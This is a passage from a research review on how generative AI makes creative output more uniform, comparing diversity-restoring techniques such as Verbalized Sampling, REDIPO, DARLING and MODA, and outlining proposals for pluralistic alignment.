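An earlier estimate was much larger. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) reviewed 28 studies with 8,214 participants and found that AI reduced the diversity of ideas by 0.86 standard deviations. Only a few of those studies measured diversity, so the newer, smaller estimate is more reliable.

How much answers converge also depends on the type of task. De Rooij and Biskjaer, interviewed by Dolan (2026) in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, found the most convergence when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and less in very open exercises, such as listing uses for a paperclip. They compared the effect to fixation, the tendency of people who have seen an example to stay close to it.

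In some of the 19 studies, researchers compared essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common, and the later works were also slightly less varied. In a few others, people did a new task after they had stopped using AI, and their ideas still seemed more alike than other people's. Each finding comes from only a few studies, and there is little evidence about music.

### Models compared with people

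If each writer used a different assistant, their stories might stay varied. Wenger and Kenett (2025) tested this idea in *We're Different, We're the Same* by giving three standard creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. One test asks for creative uses for an object such as a fork. Another gives a starting word and asks for a chain of up to 20 words, where each is the next word that comes to mind. The third asks for ten words as unrelated to each other as possible.

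For the main comparison, the researchers used seven models, each from a different developer, so that near-copies of one model couldn't account for the similarity. They scored originality by how far an answer was in meaning from the prompt or, in the third test, how far apart the ten words were in meaning. They scored variability as one minus the average embedding similarity between different respondents' answers.

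| Test | Originality, models | Originality, people | Variability, models | Variability, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for an object | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Chain of words | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Unrelated words | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individually, the models were about as original as people, but on every test the models' answers were much more alike than people's. The format of the answers explains only part of this similarity. When Wenger and Kenett kept only the one-word uses for each object, the gap narrowed but remained, at 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people, where a higher score means more varied answers.

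Five models from Meta's Llama family varied almost as much as the unrelated models did (0.441 compared with 0.445), so switching to another company's assistant would have added hardly any more variety than switching between versions of Llama. Telling the models to be bold and original and promising them $200 for the best score raised variability on the object test from 0.459 to 0.576. Telling them to be bland and unoriginal also raised it, to 0.492.

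*Large language models are homogeneously creative* (Wenger and Kenett, 2026) compared models from 2024 or earlier with people recruited online. Some of those people could have used AI, which would have made the human answers more alike and hidden part of the gap in variety between human and model answers. But the answers that earlier studies had collected in person were about as varied overall as the ones collected online.

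In this comparison, models differed from people by 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations, depending on the test. In de Rooij and Biskjaer's analysis, people who used AI differed from people who didn't by only a third of a standard deviation. The studies measured different things, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but such a large gap suggests that people keep much of their variety when they work with AI. They can ignore a suggestion, change it or mix it with their own ideas. Someone who just wants lunch is more likely to accept the first café suggested, and if the assistant books the table itself, they lose the chance to pick a different one.

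### Effects on writing, knowledge and culture

SCIMEX's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 880,000 texts, including news articles, academic papers, Reddit stories and political speeches. The analysis found that writing styles became sharply less varied around ChatGPT's release, and that language became less complex as use of AI grew. The timing alone can't prove that AI was responsible, but the researchers also had AI edit writing by people whose personal traits they knew, and found those traits harder to infer from the edited versions.

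According to that analysis, AI made styles more alike without changing the overall meaning. Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, propose nearly the reverse, that AI makes wording more varied but ideas more alike. They tested this on personal statements by 372,793 college applicants. The two accounts of style may be compatible, since AI could give each essay a richer vocabulary while making different writers sound the same. The accounts are harder to reconcile on ideas, which matter more here because readers lose less from a shared style than from a shared plot.

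A study found that chatbots offer a narrower range of claims than a web search. In its press release on the study, the University of Copenhagen warns of a growing risk of "knowledge collapse" as more people turn to chatbots for information. Nobody has yet observed such a collapse, which would require people to stop using other sources. The newer models in the study also mostly gave a wider range of claims than the older ones.

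Predictions of cultural flattening go further beyond the evidence. Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) discusses an experiment by Arend Hintze, Frida Proschinger Åström and Jory Schossau, in which AI systems repeatedly described an image and generated a new one from the description. The images converged on bland, stock scenes, although nobody retrained the systems or gave them new data. The experiment measured what the systems do when left alone. People rarely use them that way, and a person who dislikes a stock image can ask for something else.

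In an opinion paper, researchers at the University of Southern California express a broader fear that unchecked standardization of speech, writing and thought could reduce humanity's collective wisdom and ability to adapt (Grimmett, *AI may be making us think and write more alike*). The drop of a third of a standard deviation in short creative tasks is weak support for this prediction.

The problem might remain even if assistants knew each person's tastes. The computational social scientist Sandra Matz argues in CBS News' *AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why* that AI tends to pick safe options within a user's preferences and so nudges people towards conventional choices. For example, an assistant might recommend different films to fans of thrillers and fans of comedies, but recommend the same thriller to every thriller fan.

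Models could also become more alike by learning from one another's output. Argus Lab's *AI and creativity* (2024), from Wenger's research group at Duke University, predicts that developers will train new models on more and more AI-written text from the web. Experiments have shown that training a model on its own answers can make those answers less varied, but the effect of AI text across the whole web is still a forecast.

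So far, assistants don't seem to be becoming more alike. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared models released from 2024 to 2026 using 25 measures of content and form. Over that period, individual models repeated themselves more, but different models did not become more similar to one another. This is good for variety if people use many different assistants, but bad if most people use the same one.

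Some sameness might even help new ideas form. *A Theory of Information, Variation* (2025) accepts that AI flattens knowledge within specialized fields, but argues that it also turns this knowledge into consistent modules that people can combine across fields. A biologist who gets a standard account of an idea from economics may be able to use it sooner than one who has to sort through ten competing accounts. The argument is theoretical, and its author expects the benefit only if people actively look for such combinations.

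### Reasons to give everyone the same answer

People can rely more easily on an assistant whose answers they can predict. This matters most for contested questions. If an assistant defended the death penalty on Monday and attacked it on Tuesday, anyone who asked on both days would reasonably wonder whether its other answers changed too. But only the approach has to stay the same, such as always explaining the main positions. The examples can vary. Similarly, people asking for the capital of Georgia benefit if the assistant always checks which Georgia they mean. Predictability matters less for a request like "name a tree", because people don't rely on getting a particular answer, and someone who asks for a film a second time probably wants a different one.

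Predictability can do harm when a user asks an assistant how many atoms are in a lump of sulfur. A careful user who gets a new number each time will notice that something is wrong, but a wrong number is much easier to believe if it never changes.

Some work also has to be reproducible. A researcher who uses a model to sort 10,000 survey comments needs to be able to repeat the analysis, and a programmer can't easily test software whose output keeps changing. But they only need to reproduce their own results, not get the same results as everyone else. The random draws that select each token start from a number called a seed. Software that records the seed can repeat the draws exactly, as long as the model and everything else that affects them stay the same. An assistant could therefore suggest a different film to every user and still reproduce any of the suggestions later. Recording the seed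 wouldn't correct a wrong answer to the sulfur question, though, or justify choosing a side on the death penalty at random.

Fairness is another reason for consistency, because people who ask the same thing seem entitled to the same treatment. If two students ask about the sulfur and only one gets the right number, the other has a legitimate complaint. Two voters also have a legitimate complaint if one hears only the case for the death penalty and the other only the case against. For the questions about trees and films, an assistant can also treat people equally by giving each of them the same chance of every good answer. The question about Georgia may deserve different answers if one person has mentioned a flight to Tbilisi and another a flight to Atlanta. In the café example, identical advice produces the unequal result, because 30 people eat and 70 don't.

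But variety makes unfair treatment harder to detect. Suppose an assistant suggests worse-paid careers to women than to men. If its answers are fixed, an auditor can find the difference by asking two questions that differ only in the person's sex. If its answers vary at random, the auditor has to collect many answers to each version of the question to distinguish the pattern from chance.

Lastly, an answer may be common because it suits most people. When the assistant knows nothing about a person's tastes and can suggest only one film, the most widely liked one is most likely to please them. The same reasoning favours the more common meaning when the assistant has to guess what an ambiguous question means, and the model's most frequent answer when it can't check a calculation. It doesn't apply to the tree, where every answer suits people equally well, and it can't settle the question of the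 death penalty, because a majority can be wrong.

Even for films, the argument works only if the answer a model gives most often is also the one people like best. Models rarely named orange as a fruit, although it was the first that many people thought of. The first example people think of also isn't always their favourite. Popularity can also make an answer less appealing. Many parents would like a popular name less if they knew how many other children were about to get it, so an assistant that suggested the same name to all of them would gradually make it a worse suggestion.

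## Which methods bring back variety, and what do they cost?

Someone who keeps getting the same suggestion can change the assistant's settings or reword the request. Rewording takes almost no effort, but it helps only the people who think of it. The company behind the assistant can also retrain it, which takes money and data but changes the answers everyone gets.

### Sampling settings

The simplest remedy is to raise the temperature, which makes less likely answers more probable. But most chat apps don't offer the setting, and it may have no effect even where it is available. For *The One-Word Census*, Parikh reran the prompts at temperature zero, which should have made each model give the same answer every time. For 47 of the 105 models, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on, the answers varied as much as before, so the companies serving them probably ignore the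 setting.

Where raising the temperature does increase variety, it can also lower quality. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026), small fine-tuned models wrote stories at temperatures from 0.6 to 1.1. An AI judge rated the stories lower as the temperature rose, and beyond a certain point the stories stopped becoming more varied.

Min-p sampling is meant to make high temperatures safer. It drops every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. If that fraction is a tenth and "oak" has a probability of 60%, only tokens with at least 6% remain. Jiang and colleagues found that answers stayed very similar with min-p. Schaeffer and colleagues point to a reanalysis of human ratings collected by min-p's developers, which found that min-p did no better than ordinary sampling on variety, quality or the balance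 between them. Min-p's failure is therefore weak evidence about whether other remedies would work.

### Asking for something different

People can also ask for a less obvious answer. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, together they named 12 different fruits, compared with four when asked for any fruit. But durian made up 44% of the answers, rambutan 34%, and the top three fruits together 84%, so asking for an unusual fruit mostly replaced one common answer with another.

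Schaeffer and colleagues got better results when they tested metaphors. They asked 15 models for metaphors about 12 subjects, using a plain request and five rewordings, and collected 50 answers for each combination. In one rewording, they asked for a "creative" metaphor. In another, they told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, and in a third, they told it to work out what most models would write and do something else.

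All five rewordings raised the variety of the answers' embeddings. Effective rank, one of the measures, estimates how many independent directions the embeddings spread across. With the poet prompt, it rose from 17 to 29 on average within a single model, and from 44 to 120 when the researchers pooled all the models' answers. The most successful rewording also produced the shortest answers, so length doesn't explain the gains.

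It is less clear that the answers contained more ideas. An AI model tried to label the main idea of each metaphor. Among the answers it could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% with the strongest rewordings. But the variety of ideas rose only from the equivalent of 3.3 equally common ideas to 4.0, which could be chance. The model also failed to classify 39% to 45% of the reworded answers, compared with 20% of the plain ones. Some of the unclassified metaphors may be original and others just confused, but the researchers didn't measure quality.

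They used the experiment to challenge Jiang and colleagues' original conclusion that the remedy had to be a change to training. The failure of one sampling rule doesn't show that prompts will fail too, and Jiang and colleagues hadn't shown that any change to training would work. A company can also put a better prompt in its system prompt, so users don't have to do anything.

Prompts can restore some of the lost variety without retraining, but not all of it. Springer and colleagues compared stories from base and post-trained versions of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models with up to 72 billion parameters. Prompting the post-trained models to brainstorm first or write several stories in one response made their stories more varied, but still much less varied than those from the base models. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, while larger post-trained models usually wrote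 less varied ones.

### Asking for a distribution

Zhang and colleagues propose a more specific prompt, which they call Verbalized Sampling. Instead of asking for a joke about coffee, the user asks for five jokes and the probability of each. To get rarer jokes, the user can ask only for those with a probability below 10%.

In their explanation, a post-trained model tends to give the most probable response to any prompt, partly because raters preferred typical text. If the prompt asks for one joke, the model keeps giving the most probable joke. If the prompt asks for five, the model gives the most probable list, which will contain several different jokes because lists rarely repeat the same joke five times. If the prompt also asks for probabilities, the most probable response describes how common different answers are. The model may have learned these frequencies from its pretraining text,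 and post-training may not have erased them.

In one test of Verbalized Sampling, the model had to name a US state. Asked directly, it answered California 95% of the time and Texas almost all the rest. With Verbalized Sampling, the probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet gave, averaged over ten attempts, were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text, with a KL divergence of only 0.12.

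This result supports the explanation. It also shows that states people write about more often still get higher probabilities. If film suggestions followed the same pattern, their variety would reflect how much people have written about each film, which isn't the same as how many people would enjoy it.

In creative writing, Verbalized Sampling produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct requests and raised human ratings by 25.7%. It recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity without making answers less accurate or less safe, and more capable models gained more. However, quality fell when the researchers asked for too many answers at once. The method also returns several answers, so if the user wants only one joke, someone or something still has to choose it.

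Asking for probabilities may not be what makes Verbalized Sampling work. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares the method with simply asking for all the answers to a question. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, it gave 93% of the valid ones with the simple request and 78% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. Much of this gap arose because Verbalized Sampling puts its instructions in the system prompt. GPT-4o gave only 76% when the researchers moved the simple request there too. With a small Llama model, asking for probabilities helped by up to six percentage points. Someone who just wants a long list of options can probably leave the probabilities out.

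### Choosing at random on request

An assistant could give each answer a suitable probability and then make the random choice itself. But *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) reports that models can describe the odds of a coin or die correctly and still give heavily biased results when asked to flip or roll it. They often exaggerate the biases that people show when making up coin flips.

The software draws each token at random using the model's probabilities, so a model's coin flips would be fair if it gave "heads" and "tails" a probability of 50% each. But training may leave those probabilities at 80% and 20%, even if the model can give the correct odds for a fair coin.

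In the paper's remedy, software makes a first draw and the model decides whether to accept it. Suppose the user wants heads 80% of the time and the software flips a fair coin. The model should accept every heads and a quarter of the tails, and the software should flip again after each rejection. Out of 100 flips, the model would accept about 50 heads and 12 or 13 tails, so about 80% of the accepted flips would be heads. This reduces the bias, but accepting tails at the right rate still requires the model to choose randomly.

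Another method, String Seed of Thought, has the model write a random string while reasoning and use it to choose an answer. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) tests it on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by asking for a shade of blue 100 times. The model named 16 different shades with the method and 18 without it.

Picking a random name is harder than flipping a coin because the request doesn't give any probabilities. Every name could be equally likely, or each could come up as often as it does in the population. Samanta and colleagues' tests suggest that rewording the request won't help much, since fine-tuned models gave nearly the same distribution of random numbers however the researchers asked.

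An assistant that can run code can use a random number generator instead. This solves the problem for a coin flip, but for a name the result depends on the list. A fair draw from ten names the model wrote itself will still produce only the names it usually suggests. A draw from a public register of names would not have this limit.

### Training on pairs that differ in variety

A developer can change the training objective, as MARA, inverse probability scaling and DMPO do, or keep a standard objective and change the data. *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment* (Samuel, Chang and Iyyer, 2026) takes the second approach. Its method, REDIPO, uses ordinary DPO on pairs of answers of similar quality, with the more distinctive answer in each pair marked as better.

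They built the training pairs from 5,535 prompts for brainstorming, creative writing and open questions, as follows:

1. The base model and the post-trained model each write 16 answers to a prompt.
2. The post-trained model rewrites the base model's answers in its own style but keeps their ideas. One of the researchers checked 30 rewrites per model and found that 70% to 93% kept the topic at least partly.
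3. An AI judge removes unsafe answers, and a reward model removes those that follow the instructions much worse than the post-trained model usually does.
4. Each remaining answer gets a distinctiveness score, which is one minus its similarity to the most similar other answer.
5. The software pairs answers with similar reward scores and marks the more distinctive one as preferred. It keeps the quarter of pairs with the largest differences in distinctiveness.

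The researchers then trained three small models on these pairs. They measured variety with NoveltyBench, which counts how many of ten answers to a prompt are meaningfully different. They measured safety with HarmBench, which measures how often a model complies with harmful requests.

| Model | Different answers, base model | Before REDIPO | After REDIPO | Harmful compliance before | Harmful compliance after |
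|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 8.8 | 2.6 | 6.0 | 4.2% | 2.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 8.2 | 5.6 | 7.4 | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.8 | 5.2 | 7.4 | 22.5% | 19.2% |

REDIPO recovered 55% to 72% of the difference in variety between the post-trained models and their base models. Prompting the post-trained models for variety recovered far less. Before REDIPO, Llama almost always answered boxing when asked to name a combat sport, but afterward it also suggested judo, wrestling and karate.

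The drops in harmful compliance are small and could be chance, so the safest conclusion is that REDIPO did not increase harmful compliance on this test. Quality also mostly held up, except that Qwen's conversation score fell from 7.5 to 7.0 out of 10, and the share of precise instructions Llama followed correctly fell from 74% to 68%. Llama's share fell even further with ordinary DPO, so part of the drop may come from further training of any kind.

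Marking the more distinctive answer as preferred was essential. When the researchers chose pairs at random from the same OLMo answers, the count rose only from 5.6 to 5.8. Matching the answers on quality also matters. An earlier method, DDPO, gives more weight to distinctive answers without this matching. In a separate test on story prompts with Qwen, DDPO reached 6.8 different answers and REDIPO reached 5.9, but DDPO raised harmful compliance from 4% to 30%, while REDIPO raised it to 7.5%. REDIPO's effect on safety therefore depends on the prompts.

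### Rewarding quality and difference together

Reinforcement learning can also reward variety directly. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, do this with a method called DARLING. For each prompt, the model writes eight answers, and a classifier trained on human judgements decides which ones mean the same thing. The reward for each answer is

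reward = quality × share of the other answers that differ from it

Suppose seven of the eight answers are "oak" and one is "birch", and all have a quality of 1. Each oak differs from one of the seven other answers, so it earns 1/7. The birch differs from all seven and earns 1. Because the formula multiplies difference by quality, a strange answer of very low quality earns little. But if all eight answers are "oak", they all earn zero, and the reward gives no signal in favour of "birch".

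Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 real chat prompts to compare DARLING with GRPO, which rewards quality alone. The win rate below is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the model's answer to a reference answer, adjusted for length.

| Model and training | Different answers out of ten | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no further training | 5.3 | 32% |
| with GRPO | 2.1 | 49% |
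| with DARLING | 5.5 | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no further training | 3.0 | 45% |
| with GRPO | 2.3 | 73% |
| with DARLING | 4.3 | 80% |

For the smaller model, DARLING mainly prevented the loss of variety that GRPO caused. REDIPO started with a model of the same name and nearly the same variety and raised it to 7.4 different answers, but it didn't improve general quality. DARLING therefore suits a developer who wants better answers without losing variety, while REDIPO suits one who is happy with an assistant's quality and wants more variety.

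These scores can miss a failure to follow instructions, as one example shows. The researchers asked the larger model for a single suggestion of a shop that sells leather wallets, without the reasoning behind it. The original model answered "Amazon" all four times. After training with DARLING, it suggested Bellroy twice and Fossil and Coach once each, but it explained each choice at length despite being told not to.

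### Numbered roles

REDIPO and DARLING change a model's answers to every prompt, including those with one correct answer. *Forty Shades of Blue* avoids some of this with MODA, a method that gives the model six numbered roles. A line in the system prompt, such as "You are role 3", selects one. The roles have no preset descriptions, and training encourages the model to answer differently in each one.

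During training, each role answers the same prompt, and a reward model scores the quality of each answer. An answer gets a reward for being different only if its score passes a threshold based on five answers from the original model. The reward grows with the answer's distance from the most similar answer by another role, so one very odd answer can't raise the rewards of all the others. Penalties discourage superficial differences, such as switching languages or writing at great length.

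With this training, Qwen3-8B named 40 shades of blue in 100 attempts, up from 18. On Infinity-Chat requests that weren't used in training, the average distance between the embeddings of its answers rose from 0.13 to 0.48. DARLING reached at most 0.20. DivPO, which trains a model to prefer rare good answers to common poor ones, reached 0.27. Assigning roles to the untrained model produced much less variety than MODA, so most of the gain came from training.

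Without a role, the model gives one answer as usual. In this mode, its average score on seven general tests rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. Over four fifths of that gain came from two of the tests, and its maths and general knowledge scores barely changed.

The gains in variety were less consistent than you might expect from the averages. When the model proposed future scientific papers, MODA hardly increased variety. When the researchers let the model reason before answering, its answers to NoveltyBench became about three times as far apart, but their quality fell from 4.9 to 3.4.

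The roles' answers can also differ less than they seem to. Asked for a book that often appears on lists of the best books, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six. With MODA, the six roles named six different books, but four of them were *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. The model may have learned to vary the title while staying close to one pattern, and some of these books are not obvious choices for such lists.

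### Planning before writing

Springer and colleagues try to prevent the loss of variety at the start of post-training. They argue that supervised fine-tuning teaches a model how to answer well but also teaches it to choose from the narrow range of subjects in the examples. Their method, annotation-anchored training, separates these two effects.

During pretraining, the model reads documents with short tags, such as a topic, a place or characters' names, before each passage, so it learns to predict which tags could come next and what text fits them. The fine-tuning examples also contain tags, but fine-tuning doesn't train the model to predict them. The model therefore learns to write a good answer for given tags without learning to prefer the tags in the examples. When someone asks for a story, the model first writes tags, perhaps choosing Baghdad as the setting, and then writes a story to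 match. The software can hide the tags from the user.

The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1 and 2.5 billion parameters from scratch. They used entropy to measure how much the stories varied in characters, settings, genres and other features. The largest ordinary base model scored 8.56, which fell to 6.88 after normal fine-tuning. With annotation-anchored training, the score was 8.30, which closes about 85% of the gap. Average accuracy on nine knowledge and reasoning tests was 62.3%, compared with 62.4% for normal fine-tuning.

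The main drawback is that the method has to begin in pretraining. When the researchers started from an ordinary one-billion-parameter base model, they got less than half the gain. They also stopped after supervised fine-tuning, so it isn't clear whether the variety would survive preference tuning. These models are far smaller than current assistants. The tags also suit stories better than requests like "name a tree".

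### Stories can still follow the same pattern

Methods that vary a story's setting or wording may leave its structure unchanged. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, reports that stories' emotional arcs and openings became less varied even when developers used training methods designed to preserve diversity. A preliminary analysis suggests that the preference data slightly favours certain patterns, and that training then amplifies them.

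The usual measures could easily miss this. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) criticizes existing work for counting words and comparing embeddings without specifying which features of a story are worth preserving. Karouzos and colleagues found that the vocabulary of a model's answers could stay as varied as before, or become more so, while their meanings grew more alike. Most measures would rate a story about a lighthouse keeper in Maine and one about a beekeeper in Kenya as different, even if both open with the weather and end in a tearful reunion, so a developer who wants varied plots will have to measure plot directly.

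### Comparing the methods

The methods' scores aren't directly comparable, because researchers used different models, prompts and measures. DivPO, for example, roughly doubled variety in the MODA paper's tests, left it almost unchanged in the REDIPO paper's tests, and reduced it in the DARLING paper's tests. Each new method also did best in its own developers' tests. The table therefore compares what the methods require and what they change.

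| Method | Main cost | Control over variety | Variety it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | Worse answers at high settings | One setting, which some services ignore | Less likely words and answers |
| Rewording the request | Little, though the effect on quality is uncertain | The user decides each time | Often a different common answer |
| Verbalized Sampling | A longer response, and a choice to make | The user sets the number of answers and their rarity | Several answers in one response |
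| REDIPO | A few hours of training on one chip, plus generating the data | Fixed by training | Ideas that the base model still produces |
| DARLING | Reinforcement learning with a trained classifier | Fixed by training | Different meanings among good answers |
| MODA | Reinforcement learning with several roles | A role in the system prompt turns it on | Differences between the roles' answers |
| Annotation-anchored training | Adding tags to the pretraining data | Fixed by training, though tags are sampled each time | Subjects, settings and characters |

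Control over variety matters because some requests have only one right answer. Samuel and colleagues warn that using REDIPO on factual tasks could encourage varied but wrong answers. A model with separate modes can suggest films in one and calculate the number of sulfur atoms in the other, provided something switches modes correctly. *PRISM* (2026) criticizes most existing methods for not letting people turn variety up on demand, and trains models to let them do so. Matching the spread of opinion in a population would need even finer control, because the assistant would have to give each view at a particular rate.

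## What do proposals for pluralistic alignment ask of an assistant?

Suppose someone asks an assistant, "Should I take a job far away when my parents are ageing?" People disagree about how much adult children owe their parents, so an assistant that gives everyone the same advice favors one side for every user. Proposals for pluralistic alignment offer three alternatives.

### Three kinds of pluralism

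Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) named and defined these alternatives in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. They call an answer reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. All the reasonable answers to a question make up its Overton window, a term from political science for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable.

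| Kind | Requirement | Advice about the job |
|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Present every reasonable answer | One response with the case for going, the case for staying, and compromises such as a one-year trial |
| Steerable pluralism | Answer faithfully from a specified perspective | Advice to stay, if the person asks for a view that puts duty to parents first |
| Distributional pluralism | Give each answer as often as a chosen population does | "Go" in 60% of conversations and "stay" in 40%, if a survey found that split |

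One assistant can't always satisfy all three. If it explains both sides to everyone, it never gives the plain "go" or "stay" that people gave in the survey. Steerable pluralism also doesn't settle what to tell someone who hasn't specified a perspective.

The definitions cover both matters of taste and contested values. Steering works for either, since a person can ask for a thriller as easily as for advice that puts family first. Overton pluralism suits contested values better, because these usually involve only a handful of positions and people can learn from the reasons for a view they reject. Few people want to hear every reasonable film suggestion, so for films an assistant can offer only a short list.

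Distributional pluralism suits questions of taste better than questions of values. An unusual film picked by chance wastes an evening at worst, but someone may act on life advice picked the same way. Sorensen and colleagues think matching a population's answers is mainly useful for simulating people, for example to test a survey before running it. They add that it may help in creative work but may be unwelcome where behaviour must be tightly controlled, as in customer support.

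### Explaining several views

*Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system that supports all three kinds of pluralism. It pairs a main model with six smaller "community" models, each fine-tuned on news or social media from the political left, centre or right. Each community model writes a comment on the user's question. For Overton pluralism, the main model combines the six comments into one response.

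The researchers tested the system on a collection of everyday situations, each with a list of relevant values. It covered more of those values than the best alternative they tried, by 28% with Llama 2 13B as the main model and by 50% with ChatGPT. Telling a model to reflect diverse values didn't reliably help, and it often produced stiff "on one hand, on the other" answers.

Those models are now old, but even with newer ones, the design would limit the main model to comments from the community models that the developer chose. A question about ageing parents would get comments from six models that differ mainly in their politics, although religion or family background may matter more. A developer can add a model for another community, but only after someone notices that it was left out.

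Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, instead train a single model to explain several views without being asked. The model learns to list perspectives and then summarize them in ordinary prose. During training, software compares its list with a reference list for the same situation and calculates two scores:

coverage = reference perspectives matched / all reference perspectives

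uniqueness = distinct perspectives in the response / all perspectives in the response

Suppose the reference list for the job question has six perspectives. A response lists four perspectives. Three match the reference list, and two of the four are nearly the same. Its coverage is 3/6 = 0.5 and its uniqueness is 3/4 = 0.75. The software matches perspectives one to one, so a vague sentence about family can't count as a match for several reference perspectives. The reward weights coverage five times as heavily as uniqueness and adds a small bonus for following the format.

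Despite its low weight, the uniqueness score stabilized the length of responses during training. Without it, responses kept growing longer because the model could raise its coverage by writing more. But when the researchers weighted the two scores equally, the model covered noticeably fewer of the reference perspectives.

On a test drawn from the same data as its training examples, a trained 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47.2 for coverage. A newer version of modular pluralism and GPT-5.4, which was prompted to give several perspectives, each scored 39.2. On OP-Bench, a benchmark of social and political questions, training raised the Qwen model's score from 0.337 to 0.428, but GPT-5.4 scored 0.441. The method helps small models a great deal, but a large model with a suitable prompt does at least as well on unfamiliar questions.

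The reference perspectives also came from an AI model, and people only reviewed them. Reviewers can reject a bad perspective more easily than they can notice a missing one. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the data may favour the values of majority groups.

### Adopting a requested view

For steerable pluralism, modular pluralism has the main model choose the community comment that best reflects the requested perspective, then base its answer on that comment. Feng and colleagues tested this with American survey questions, asking models to answer as a member of a particular group, such as a political party or religion. ChatGPT chose the group's most common answer 53.1% of the time alone and 56.4% with the community models. Averaged across both main models, the gain was largest for political parties, as one would expect from community models trained on political media.

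Another approach is to train a reward model for each group. Developers could then score the same advice about the job separately for people who put family first and people who put independence first. Training a separate model for every group takes a lot of data. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes a method that needs less data, Group Preference Optimization, which learns how to adapt to a group from a few examples of its preferences supplied at the time of use.

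Separate scores also help when an assistant has to give several groups the same answer. Sorensen and colleagues suggest treating the groups or individuals as a jury and combining their scores with a welfare function:

welfare = [(1/*n*) Σ *s*ᵢ^(1−*a*)]^(1/(1−*a*))

*s*ᵢ is juror *i*'s score for an answer, *n* is the number of jurors, and *a* sets how much extra weight the least satisfied jurors get. At *a* = 0, welfare is the average score. As *a* grows, welfare approaches the lowest score. Suppose three jurors score one answer 9, 9 and 1, and another 6, 6 and 5. The first answer has the higher average, 6.3 to 5.7, but the second has the higher lowest score, 5 to 1. Ordinary preference tuning pools everyone's ratings without making explicit how much weight the least satisfied should get.

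An assistant can't tell what a person thinks from their group alone. If 70% of people in a country would stay near their parents, an assistant that tells everyone from that country to stay misjudges the other 30%. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad categories can reduce people to stereotypes. The risk is smaller when the person states the perspective they want than when the assistant infers it from their nationality or religion.

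### Matching a population

Post-training tends to make the distribution of models' answers less like the distribution of people's opinions. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers with survey responses using Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions match. For American respondents, the distance rose from 0.37 for the base version of Llama 2 13B to 0.53 for the post-trained version, and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B. It also rose in nearly all their other comparisons.

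Modular pluralism tries to restore the spread of answers. The main model calculates its answer probabilities once for each community's comment, then averages them, weighted by each community's share of the population. Suppose three communities make up 30%, 30% and 40% of a population, and their comments lead the model to answer "go" with probabilities of 80%, 60% and 40% respectively. The combined probability is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 58%. The result is accurate only if each community model represents its community well.

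Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small Llama model directly on survey results. One question asks how high a priority the US government should give to increasing spending on education. About 54% of people called it a top priority, 34% important but not a top priority, 8% a lower priority, and 4% said it should not be done. Instead of a single example answer, the model learned from all four shares:

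loss = −Σ *P*(*y*) log *Q*(*y*)

*P* is the share of people who gave answer *y*, and *Q* is the probability the model assigns to that answer. The loss is lowest when the two match.

On questions the model hadn't seen, its average distance from the survey results fell from 0.22 to 0.13, on a measure that treats near misses as smaller errors. Adjusting the temperature, with the same setting for all questions, reduced it only to 0.17. Training on one topic also improved the match on almost every other topic, especially related ones. For example, a model trained on questions about politics did better on questions about trust in institutions.

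Open-ended answers were harder to match. Jo also used questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as "Besides books, name something people read", to which 49 of 100 people answered magazines and 43 answered newspapers. On unseen questions, training brought the model's distribution only seven percentage points closer to people's answers, leaving it about two thirds of the way from a perfect match to no overlap.

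Training on survey questions lowered the model's scores on a general knowledge test. Training on *Family Feud* raised those scores but damaged the model's creative writing. The model gave the set-up of a joke without the punchline and stopped partway through about one story in three. It had only a billion parameters, so a large assistant might not be damaged in the same way. A developer would still need to check abilities that seem unrelated to the training.

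### When training favours one side

Steerable pluralism could let a company keep one default for everyone, as long as the assistant drops it on request. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether a model trained to favour one side can still switch when asked. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two possible answers, such as whether a traveller should settle every stop in advance or decide along the way.

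The answers represent opposite ends of six cultural dimensions: individualism or collectivism, equality or hierarchy, tolerance of uncertainty or a desire for predictability, care or competition, short-term or long-term goals, and restraint or indulgence. The researchers trained one copy of a model towards each end of each dimension, making twelve copies. They set aside all the questions about work and family, and a third of the others, for testing.

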